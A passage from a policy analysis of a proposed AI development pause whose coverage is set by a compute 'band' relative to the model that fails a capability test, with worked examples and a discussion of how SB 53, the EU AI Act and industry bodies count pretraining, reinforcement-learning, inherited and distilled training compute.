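The table gives A's lead, in months, over a developer exactly at the floor. That developer trains models of the size A would have been training that many months earlier, if A had grown at the usual rate.

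| Band width | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 17.2 |

Estimates of g have usually been between 4 and 5, so a width of 3 corresponds to about 8 to 9.5 months of growth and a width of 10 to about 17 to 20 months. Growth may have slowed since. If the largest run was already above 10^26 in February 2025 and is roughly 10^27 now, it has grown by at most a factor of 3.7 a year. This is weak evidence because it rests on two data points, one of them a round number from a critic of Anthropic's bill. If g has fallen to 3, a width of 3 corresponds to a year of growth.

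A regulator can also choose the time gap first and calculate the width from it, using w = g^(m/12). One of the AI Futures Project's options for slowing development would let companies use AI in their AI research only if the model finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Nine months corresponds to a width of 2.8 at fourfold growth and 3.3 at fivefold. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a more cautious precedent. It aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, and a year corresponds to a width of 4 or 5. If American frontier companies are only about three months apart, as Amodei's remark about "a few months" might suggest, a width of 1.4 would in principle cover them at fourfold growth.

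That last figure is much too optimistic, partly because g describes the industry's largest run and is a poor guide to any one company. A company with enough chips can go from a small model to one ten times larger in a single step, without taking the 17 to 20 months in the table. This is another reason to apply the test every day of the pause.

### Why better algorithms call for a wider band

The conversion also assumes that only compute changes. In fact, researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of a each year. A developer whose largest model took C could, after m months, afford a run of C × g^(m/12). Matching A's model would by then take only T / a^(m/12). The developer can match it within m months if C is at least T / (g × a)^(m/12), so the band that covers every such developer has a width of

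w = (g × a)^(m/12)

The next table compares the widths with and without algorithmic progress. It uses g = 4 and, purely for illustration, a = 3.

| Time the band should cover | Width if only compute grows | Width with better algorithms too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 12.0 |

On these assumptions, a band width of 3 covers a little over five months, a width of 10 covers eleven months, and a width of 12 covers a year.

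After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other AI labs followed within months. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, some of them used several times less training compute. A pause triggered by o1 with a band width of 3 might have left some of those labs free to continue. Epoch AI doubts, though, that spillovers from leaders to followers are large enough to close the gap between them.

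A pause might also slow algorithmic progress. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the paused developers stop publishing related research, so developers outside the band would have fewer new ideas to copy. A regulator that based the band's width on the usual rate of progress might therefore make it somewhat too wide.

### The band applied to the invented example

When A's model triggers the pause, T is 6 units of 10^25 FLOP. A width of 3 gives a floor of 2 units, which binds A (6), B (30), C (5) and E (8). It leaves out D, whose distilled model took 1.5 units and is nearly as capable as A's. A width of 10 lowers the floor to 0.6 units, which adds D. F is below both floors if the regulator counts only F's own 0.2 units, but above both if it also counts the 4 units another company used to train the original model.

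Both band widths include E, which trained a harmless video generator. Widening a band can only add developers, so a regulator that wants to let E continue needs a way to release it from the pause after testing, like the rebuttal procedure in the EU's AI Act.

With a width of 10, the band binds the same developers as the fixed 10^25 line. If the industry grew and every total in the example rose tenfold, the fixed line would bind all six developers. The band floor would also rise tenfold, to 6 units, so the band would still bind only A, B, C, D and E.

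The results change a lot if a different developer's model fails first. The table counts only F's own 0.2 units.

| Triggering developer | T | Bound with a width of 3 | Bound with a width of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | B | A, B, C, E |
| A | 6 | A, B, C, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| C | 5 | A, B, C, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| D | 1.5 | A, B, C, D, E | All six |

On F's higher count of 4.2 units, the pause binds F in every case except B's with a width of 3.

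### Efficient and wasteful triggers

The less compute the triggering model took, the more developers the band covers. If D's model is the one that fails, a width of 10 puts the floor at 0.15 units, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the pause binds everyone in the example, including a company that only adjusted someone else's model.

A model trained with relatively little compute could realistically be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that algorithmic progress may allow high-risk systems to be built with less compute than previously believed. More recently, Sam McCandlish reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP and some were at the frontier of capability. If a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP triggered a pause with a width of 10, the floor would be 6 × 10^24, below even the European line.

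One argument for this rule is that if 1.5 units are enough to produce a dangerous ability, every developer with that much compute is closer to it than anyone had thought, so a wide pause is appropriate. The argument's strength depends on why the model needed so little compute. If its developer used a published method, rivals can copy it quickly and the low floor makes sense. If the developer used a secret method, the rivals' compute is a poor guide to what they could do in the next few months, and the pause stops many companies while adding very little safety. If the developer distilled a stronger model, T leaves out most of the computation behind the result.

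The number of extra developers might be tolerable. In the April 2025 forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 roughly doubles the number of models above it at the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. If that pattern held, each further tenfold drop would roughly double the count again. But most of the added developers would be smaller companies, which a halt of several months could put out of business.

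An efficient trigger also strengthens a lagging developer's incentive to start a pause in order to catch up, which Alaga and Schuett worried about. Under a contract between a few leading companies, a laggard could stop only the other signatories. With a band, D could stop B, which has trained a model twenty times larger.

The opposite case gets less attention and may be more dangerous. Suppose B improves its model until it fails the test, before anyone has properly tested A's or C's. With a width of 3, the floor is 10 units, so the pause binds only B. A and C can continue, even though their models are just as dangerous, because they used only a fifth or a sixth as much compute.

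One partial remedy is to let the floor fall during a pause. If a second model fails the test, the regulator recalculates the floor from whichever failed model took less compute. Testing A a week after B would then lower the floor from 10 units to 2 and also bind C. This works only if somebody tests A, and neither the band nor the pause requires A to be tested while it is outside the band. A separate rule could require testing, for example for every developer above a tenth of the floor.

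### Knowing in advance

The main objection to a band is that a developer cannot know before a trigger whether the pause will cover it, because that depends on how much compute went into somebody else's model, possibly one not publicly known. A fixed cutoff avoids this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the basic duties start on the first day a developer's training compute crosses the cutoff, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

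California law has a useful list of criteria for a good definition. Under Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on SB 53 to keep the law's definitions limited to models and developers "at the frontier". The department must consider whether people can tell, before they start training or deploying a model, that the definition will cover them, with a preference for earlier answers. It must also consider how complicated the determination is, whether parties other than the developer can verify it, comments from interested parties, and thresholds used elsewhere. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

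These criteria are a fair test of a band, although the legislators wrote them for a disclosure law, under which companies need time to prepare documents.

The band does badly on early determination, because whether a pause binds a developer depends on which model triggers it. D, at 1.5 units, can be outside a pause that A triggers but inside one that a rival triggers with a model trained on less compute. This uncertainty mainly affects planning, since developers face no penalty for having trained a model before the floor existed. But a company that signs a contract for a year of computing capacity, or promises investors a new model by spring, would like to know how likely it is to be stopped.

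One benefit of companies not knowing where the line will be is that they can't trim a training run by a few percent to stay under it, as they could with a fixed cutoff.

The band is simple to apply once the figures exist, because the regulator does one division and one comparison. But both totals have to follow the same counting rule, and a dispute about how to count affects two numbers instead of one.

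A band is harder for outsiders to verify than a fixed cutoff, because they have to estimate T as well as the developer's own total. If they can estimate each total only to within a factor of 2, their estimate of the ratio could be wrong by a factor of 4, which is more than the width of a band of 3. The triggering developer may also have reasons to misstate T. Many developers treat their training totals as trade secrets, but anyone can calculate T by multiplying the published floor by w. Rounding the floor down to a standard step, such as 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten, would hide the exact figure but widen the band slightly.

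### Publishing a provisional floor

A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a provisional floor every quarter, calculated as if the largest known model had just failed the test. In the invented example that model is B's, so with a width of 10 the provisional floor would be 3 units. A, B, C and E would then know that any pause will bind them. The real floor can never be higher than the provisional one, because no triggering model can have used more compute than the largest one.

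The actual floor can be much lower, though. D, at 1.5 units, would conclude from the provisional floor that it was safe, and then A's failed test would put the floor at 0.6 and stop it. With a width of 3, the provisional floor would be 10 units, so only B would be warned, and A, C and E would be stopped without warning. Developers above the provisional floor can therefore be sure that a triggered pause would bind them, but those below it learn almost nothing. The provisional floor works better with a wide band, because its guaranteed coverage extends to developers with less compute.

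A more useful version would start when a particular model comes under suspicion. OpenAI's evidence about Astra was still preliminary eleven days after its first warning. In a similar case, a regulator could calculate a floor from the suspect model's compute and warn the developers above it before the finding was final. They would have perhaps a week or two to prepare. The drawback is that they could also use that time to rush through as much training as possible.

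### Adding fixed limits to a band

A band can be combined with a fixed minimum, so that a pause binds a developer only if its compute reaches both T/w and the minimum. With a minimum of 10^25 FLOP (1 unit) and a width of 10, a pause that D triggers would bind A, B, C, D and E, but not F on its lower count. A company that keeps every model below 10^25 FLOP would know that no pause will bind it, an assurance that a provisional floor cannot give. The minimum could also serve as the reporting threshold, since a regulator can apply a band quickly only if it already has a list of who has trained large models.

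A rule-writer can also set a fixed maximum for the floor, such as 10^26 FLOP, however large the triggering model was. That would cover some efficient developers who would otherwise fall below the floor because the triggering model used compute wastefully. The next table shows a width of 10 with both limits, in units of 10^25 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP appears as 10.

| Compute of the triggering model | T/10 | Floor with limits at 1 and 10 |
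|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 30 | 10 |

Only developers between 10^25 and 10^26 would have to wait for the trigger to learn whether a pause binds them, because it would bind every developer above that range and none below it. This design uses two figures that legislators have already adopted, which would help with California's preference for thresholds that match those elsewhere.

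The limits bring back some of the problems of fixed cutoffs. Developers could again trim a run to stay just under 10^25. If the triggering model took less compute than the minimum, the rule would have to bind its developer by name, and it would not bind a rival whose equally dangerous model took as little compute. Such models become more likely as training methods improve, so the minimum would need to come down over time. A power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which allows only increases, could not lower it. The maximum would instead become too low as training runs grow. More developers would pass 10^26, until the maximum set the floor in nearly every pause and the band had almost no effect.

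## Counting pretraining and post-training compute

A band compares two totals, so its result depends on how developers count them. The invented example gave A's model 4 units of pretraining and 2 of post-training, where a unit is 10^25 FLOP. A real developer would have to work out such figures from either the design of the model or the chips that trained it. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act and lets developers choose between them.

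### Counting from the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the chips multiply each weight in use by some number and add the product to a running sum. This step, the forward pass, costs two operations per weight. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights so that the model's error shrinks. The backward pass costs about four operations per weight: two to carry the error back through the model and two to calculate the change to the weight. The two passes together cost about six, which gives a simple formula:

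training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose A's model has 500 billion (5 × 10^11) active parameters and A pretrained it on 1.33 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.33 × 10^13) ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is A's 4 units.

The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. If A's model had 2 × 10^12 parameters in total and used a quarter of them at a time, counting all of them would give 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is four times the correct figure and would put A over the American cutoff of 10^26.

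The formula leaves out some smaller computations, mainly part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Meta trained that model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. A model trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed calculation.

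### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the fastest a chip can calculate. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, it is about 10^15 operations a second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilization in language-model training at 20 to 60 percent.

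Suppose A's records show that pretraining occupied 20,000 H100s for 90 days, and A assumes 40 percent utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 20,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first method gave 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same run.

### Why the two counts disagree

In A's case, an error in the assumed utilization most likely explains the mismatch. The counts would match if the chips had run at about 26 percent of peak speed, which is within the normal range of 20 to 60 percent. Over that range, the same chips running for the same 90 days give between 3.1 and 9.3 units, a factor of 3, which is as wide as the narrower band discussed above.

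One of the European Commission's examples seems to have this problem. The Commission takes an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, assumes 50 percent utilization, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the first formula, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as for any other language model in the annex. Either the chips ran far below 50 percent utilization, or the hours covered much more than ordinary training of that one model.

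A developer could measure utilization instead of assuming it, but the result depends on the method. Engineers usually multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, then divide by peak speed. That calculation already contains the first formula, so the two methods will agree automatically, and their agreement is not evidence that the count is right. Reading activity from the chips themselves gives an independent figure, but it includes work that the first formula leaves out. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them once adds as many as two operations per weight to the usual six, an increase of up to a third.

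Counting compute from a chip's peak speed also requires knowing the number format used. Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster and less precisely, in 8. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the peak speed of the H800, a version of the H100, as 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits and 1.513 × 10^15 at 8 bits, so using the wrong one makes the count wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

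Regulators and industry largely agree that an operation counts as one operation whatever its number format. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that, for the same number of operations, higher precision makes a model only marginally better. But they are less consistent about experimental models with one-bit weights, where they suggest the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16, based on how little energy the simpler operations use. A developer using that figure could report a total about 38 times smaller than if every operation counted equally, so a rule would need to settle the question before anyone trains a large model with one-bit weights.

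Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates for published models and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is about 5 units in A's case. If regulators were to use only one method, Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware count, because it is simple and reveals less about a company's design secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, accepts both methods in its *Issue Brief: Measuring Training Compute* but calls the model-based one more precise and often preferable.

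A developer's choice of method hardly matters for a disclosure law unless its total is near the cutoff, but it matters more for a band. If the regulator calculates T from A's chips and a rival calculates its own total from its model, the floor will be too high relative to the rival's figure, and the rival may escape the pause. A pause rule should therefore require everyone to use the same method, or both.

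### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating each token of the model's attempts takes a forward pass, which uses about 2 operations per parameter. Training on that token takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use about 6.

Suppose A's model generated 5 × 10^12 tokens of attempts and A trained it on all of them. At 8 operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is A's 2 units of post-training. Generating the attempts accounts for 0.5 of a unit and training on them for the other 1.5.

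It is debatable whether to count the compute a model uses to write the answers it is then trained on, since writing them changes no weights. Erben and colleagues would count it, because the answers come from the model in its current state and would be of little use for training a different one. Their test case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took 10^11, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

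Language models are less extreme, but developers may not train on everything their models write. If A's model had written four tokens for each one that A trained on, the writing would have used 2 units instead of 0.5. A's total would then be 7.5 units if discarded attempts count and 6 if they don't.

Scoring the attempts can also use a lot of compute. Scoring a math answer might only require comparing two numbers, but the scorer for an essay is often another AI model, called a reward model, which also has to be trained. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which Epoch AI published jointly with writers from a Google DeepMind newsletter.

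Whether to count safety training is also disputed. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as they justify each exemption in a report that others can audit. They argue that counting this work would discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption because the same training often also improves a model's abilities. The case against the exemption looks stronger in a pause, because an exemption could decide whether a company has to stop, giving developers a strong incentive to describe ordinary training as safety training.

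Reinforcement learning compute is also much harder to estimate from chip use. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the article and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. At 10 percent utilization, A's 2 units would occupy its 20,000 chips for about 116 days, longer than the 90 days of pretraining. If a regulator knew only that the chips ran for 206 days and assumed 40 percent utilization throughout, it would credit A with about 14 units instead of 6.

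### How large post-training has become

When EU legislators were drafting the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so leaving out the rest did little harm. For example, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on example answers, one of its main post-training stages, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of pretraining.

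Reinforcement learning for reasoning has increased the compute used in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 used less than a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, used for pretraining. For DeepSeek's R1, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training is growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining is growing four- to fivefold a year.

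Growth at that speed has to end quickly. If reinforcement learning compute starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases would bring it to ten times pretraining compute in six to ten months. After that, a company could increase it only about as fast as it could get more chips.

Few leading developers publish how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training, so more recent evidence is patchy. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI treats the claim that o1 was built on GPT-4o as a best guess. If SemiAnalysis is right, counting only pretraining compute would give all these models the same total, though the later ones were much more capable. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its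 problems with pretraining, so post-training's share of compute need not keep rising.

Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing agency's site and so a weaker source, reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. It isn't clear whether "compute" here means operations, chip time or money, and the choice makes a large difference. If a developer gave both stages the same chip time, with 25 percent utilization in pretraining and 10 percent in reinforcement learning, only 29 percent of its operations would be in reinforcement learning.

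Epoch AI argues more broadly that a plain sum of operations is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. One reason is that an operation of reasoning training currently adds more ability than an operation of further pretraining. Another is that developers spend compute on things that rules often don't count, including reward models and the stronger models from which they distill weaker ones. Tools such as web search or a coding environment can also improve a finished model without more training, and neither formula accounts for that. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny.

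### What the existing rules count

California's definition is the shortest. In ETO AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Integer operations count too, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by changing the number format. But the law gives no formula or margin of error, and its definitions don't explain which modifications are "material". A company and the state could reasonably disagree about whether to count written attempts.

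The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) go into much more detail. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. For the 10^25 threshold, developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any compute that directly helps to update the weights. The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but training a model on its own attempts plainly updates its weights, and generating those attempts contributes to its capabilities. The rule also covers the compute used to generate some synthetic data and to train models that a developer merges or builds on.

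The annex also lists compute that developers may leave out. They need not count tests that only diagnose a model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, or experiments that contributed only what the researchers learned from them. They may also exclude the training of reward models and recalculation to save memory. The Commission notes that the list may change as the technology does.

| Activity | SB 53 | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
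|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | No specific rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts under the general rule | No specific rule |
| Writing attempts to train on | No specific rule | Counts under the general rule | No specific rule |
| Training a reward model | No specific rule | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No specific rule | Excluded | No specific rule |
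| Recalculation to save memory | No specific rule | Excluded | Excluded |
| Failed or discarded experiments | No specific rule | Excluded | Excluded |
| Permitted error | None stated | 30% of the reported estimate | 5% from approximations |

The Forum's 5 percent tolerance applies to shortcuts in the arithmetic, such as ignoring minor parts of the model, while the Commission's 30 percent tolerance applies to the whole estimate. The estimate must be accurate to within that margin in the developer's best judgment, and the developer must document its assumptions.

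A 30 percent error is tolerable for a threshold that only triggers a conversation with a regulator, but it is large for a band because errors in the two totals can compound. A band with a nominal width of 3 could have a real width anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6.

Casper and colleagues object to the exclusions themselves. They would count all the compute a developer spends on the way to the final system, including recalculation and discarded versions, because developers could hide work in any excluded activity. They exempt openly available resources that the developer got for free, and they admit that basic research is a gray area.

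Their broader count would make the totals much larger. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. If A's 6 units were a similar share, the broader count would be between 27 and 63 units. The true number of operations would be lower, because these shares measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

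In a band, the broad count could also exempt companies that the pause should bind. A leading company has to find out what works, whereas a follower can skip many of the failed experiments. Counting experiments would then raise the leader's total, and the band's floor with it, by more than the follower's total. The evidence for this pattern is thin, as MiniMax fits it and Z.ai doesn't. Still, the possibility is a reason to prefer the narrower count for a pause, even if the broader one is better for a disclosure law.

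### How the counting rule decides who must stop

Leaving out post-training compute can change which companies a band binds, because companies spend different shares of their compute on it. In the invented example, post-training makes up 60 percent of C's total, a third of A's and B's, 7 percent of D's and none of E's. If the shares were equal, leaving it out would lower T and every rival's total in proportion, and the band would bind the same companies.

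If both stages count, a pause that A triggers with a width of 3 does not bind D, because D's total of 1.5 units is below the floor of 2. If only pretraining counts, T is 4 units and the floor drops to 1.33. D's pretraining took 1.4 units, so D has to stop, although neither company has done anything differently.

The next table repeats the comparison for other triggering developers, still with a width of 3. It counts only the compute that F itself spent.

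| Triggering developer | Floor, pretraining only | Bound | Floor, both stages | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.67 | B, E | 10 | B |
| A | 1.33 | A, B, C, D, E | 2 | A, B, C, E |
| C | 0.67 | A, B, C, D, E | 1.67 | A, B, C, E |
| D | 0.47 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.5 | A, B, C, D, E |

When A or C triggers the pause, the pretraining-only count does better because it includes D, whose model is nearly as capable as theirs. But it includes D because D did little post-training, which has no bearing on how dangerous D's model is, so the better result is luck. When B triggers the pause, the same count adds E, whose video generator is harmless.

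Counting only pretraining can also release a company that ought to stop. If the width is 1.5 and both stages are counted, a pause that A triggers has a floor of 4 units and binds C, whose total is 5. If only pretraining is counted, the floor is 2.67 and C's total is 2, so C can continue with a model equal to A's. This mistake will become more common if companies rely more on reinforcement learning, because those that rely on it most will have the smallest pretraining totals relative to their models' ability.

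Leaving out post-training compute moves no company's total across 10^25 or 10^26 in this example, so each fixed cutoff would bind the same companies either way. But a company with 8 units of pretraining and 4 of reinforcement learning would be over the 10^26 cutoff if both were counted and under it if only pretraining were.

The counting rule has to exist before the first pause, because afterwards every company near the floor will have a stake in how compute is counted. D and companies like it would want A's total to be as large as possible. If they persuaded the regulator to include attempts that A discarded, T could rise from 6 to 7.5 units and the floor from 2 to 2.5, and any company between 2 and 2.5 units could resume work. A would prefer a low total, since it has to stop in any case and a lower floor stops more of its competitors.

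## Counting repeated runs, inherited models and distillation

A developer can apply the counting formulas correctly and still not know which training to count toward which model. Companies make several products from one pretrained model, restart failed runs, build on weights published by others, and train small models on the answers of large ones. A model's total can differ several-fold depending on how a rule treats these cases.

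### Versions, failed runs and merged models

Suppose developer A pretrains a base model with 4 units of compute (one unit is 10^25 FLOP), then makes three products from it, using 2 units of post-training for each. A regulator could count A's compute in three ways.

| Rule | Figure for A |
|---|---|
| Count only the final run | 2 units per product |
| Count everything in the model's ancestry | 6 units per product |
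| Count all of the developer's training over a fixed period | 10 units, if all the work falls within the period |

A rule that counts only the final training run is easy to avoid. A developer can stop a run halfway, save the weights and start a "new" run from them, which halves its counted compute.

An ancestry rule adds up all the training that shaped a model's weights, whatever the developer called the earlier stages. If A built each product from the one before, the totals would be 6, 8 and 10 units. That is reasonable, because the third product has had the most training in total.

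The European Commission's guidelines come closest to this rule. They treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model, including merging, distillation and quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits). They don't specify whether three products made side by side should be counted together, at 10 units, or separately, at 6 units each. Their general principle of counting compute that contributed to a model's capabilities suggests 6, since training one product adds nothing to the others.

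Developers also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. Under the guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute used to train the weights it combines. If A merged two of its products, adding their totals would give 12 units, but that would count the shared pretraining twice. A rule should therefore state that each operation counts once, which would give 8 units here.

Suppose a fault ruins a pretraining run after 3 units, and A goes back to a copy it saved at 2.5 units and continues to 4. The chips have performed 4.5 units of work, but only 4 contributed to the finished weights. A developer that calculates training compute from chip use would have to subtract the lost half unit.

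If A instead abandons a separate 5-unit run because of disappointing results, that run contributes nothing to its released models, but A still has the 5-unit model and could resume training it at any time. A band uses a developer's largest model, released or not, so it should count unfinished models too. Otherwise a company could escape a pause by declaring its largest run abandoned.

A fixed-period rule would cover all this work, including experiments that never enter a released model. Legislators have tried similar measures in dollars. New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The text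 of the federal FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office includes a spending measure that covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation.

Period totals would mislead in a pause, though. A seventh company that trained twenty small models in a year, each with 0.3 units, would have a yearly total of 6 units, the same as the triggering model's, although none of its models would come near A's. A company that finished a 20-unit model fourteen months ago and has trained little since would fall outside a twelve-month window.

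A test that binds developers should therefore use the highest ancestry total among a developer's models. Casper and colleagues make the related suggestion that policymakers regulate developers or "model families" because models from the same base often behave alike. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that two partners could not each report half of a run.

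### Inherited compute under SB 53

The ancestry rule is harder to apply when the ancestor model belongs to another company. Developer F built on another company's open-weight model, so its total is either 0.2 or 4.2 units, depending on whether that model's training compute counts. The wording of California's SB 53 could support either total.

In AGORA's copy of the law, a frontier model's compute includes "the original training run" and any later modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The passage does not limit the original run to one the developer did itself. On this reading, a company that fine-tunes a large open-weight model could become a frontier developer if the original training and the fine-tuning together exceed 10^26 operations.

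The law's separate definition of a frontier developer, however, favors counting only the company's own work. It requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and a company that only fine-tunes has used a small fraction of that amount. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definition of the model almost word for word but drops the phrase about what the person has used, so the argument is weaker there.

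Curl (2025), in the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the California statute supports the cumulative reading, but sees problems both with counting inherited compute and with excluding it. Airbnb, for example, makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If inherited compute counts, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a Qwen model for customer service. The cumulative total may also be impossible to calculate, since Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. If inherited compute doesn't count, application developers such as Cursor and Character.AI could offer models near the frontier with little oversight.

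Curl's middle proposal is to count a model's compute cumulatively but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl admits that this line is also ambiguous. Curl would have California's Department of Technology draw it, although the department can only recommend changes.

A pause would need some limit of this kind. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Many of the originals were small, but if a pause counted inherited compute without exception, it would bind every hobbyist who had adjusted a large one. But "substantial" is a poor word for a rule that has to work within hours, because companies near the line would dispute its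 meaning just as the pause took effect.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The European Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights toward a model's total. But a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its "provider", with the legal duties that follow, only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines call this threshold an indicative criterion.

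For F, a third of the original compute would be 1.33 units. F used 0.2 units, or 5 percent of the original, so it does not become the provider, even though its model took 4.2 units in total to train.

If a modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. F would also stay below the substitute figure of 0.33 units. But a company that used 0.5 units to modify the same model would be exempt if it knew the total and covered if it didn't, so modifiers have a reason to find out the total.

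The Commission made the test relative because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify. Heim and Koessler mention a small robotics model, Swift, that would easily exceed the threshold because its fine-tuning used about twice as much compute as its pretraining.

A third is probably too high a threshold for a pause. If a different company had done the reasoning training behind R1 (about a fifth of pretraining compute, by Epoch AI's estimates) or o1 (less than a tenth), it would not have become a provider, even though that training greatly improved both models. A chain of companies could also add a lot of training without any of them reaching a third. If three companies in a row each added just under a third of the total so far, the final model would have about 2.4 times the original training compute.

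Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could let developers stay under a compute threshold: fine-tuning, model reuse (which includes distillation), model expansion and heavier use of compute when a model answers questions. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and they worried that a developer could keep a model below the threshold at first and then add capability through extensive fine-tuning. They argue that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical because it is very widespread and typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. They propose a lower limit of 15 percent for counting fine-tuning.

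The 15 percent figure is rounded up from 14.4 percent and comes from a formula in earlier research on scaling. In that research, raising training compute by 14.4 percent lowers a model's prediction error by about 2 percent, which is roughly the smallest improvement that experimenters can distinguish from chance. Fine-tuning would count toward the threshold only above 15 percent, whether the developer did it all at once or in installments.

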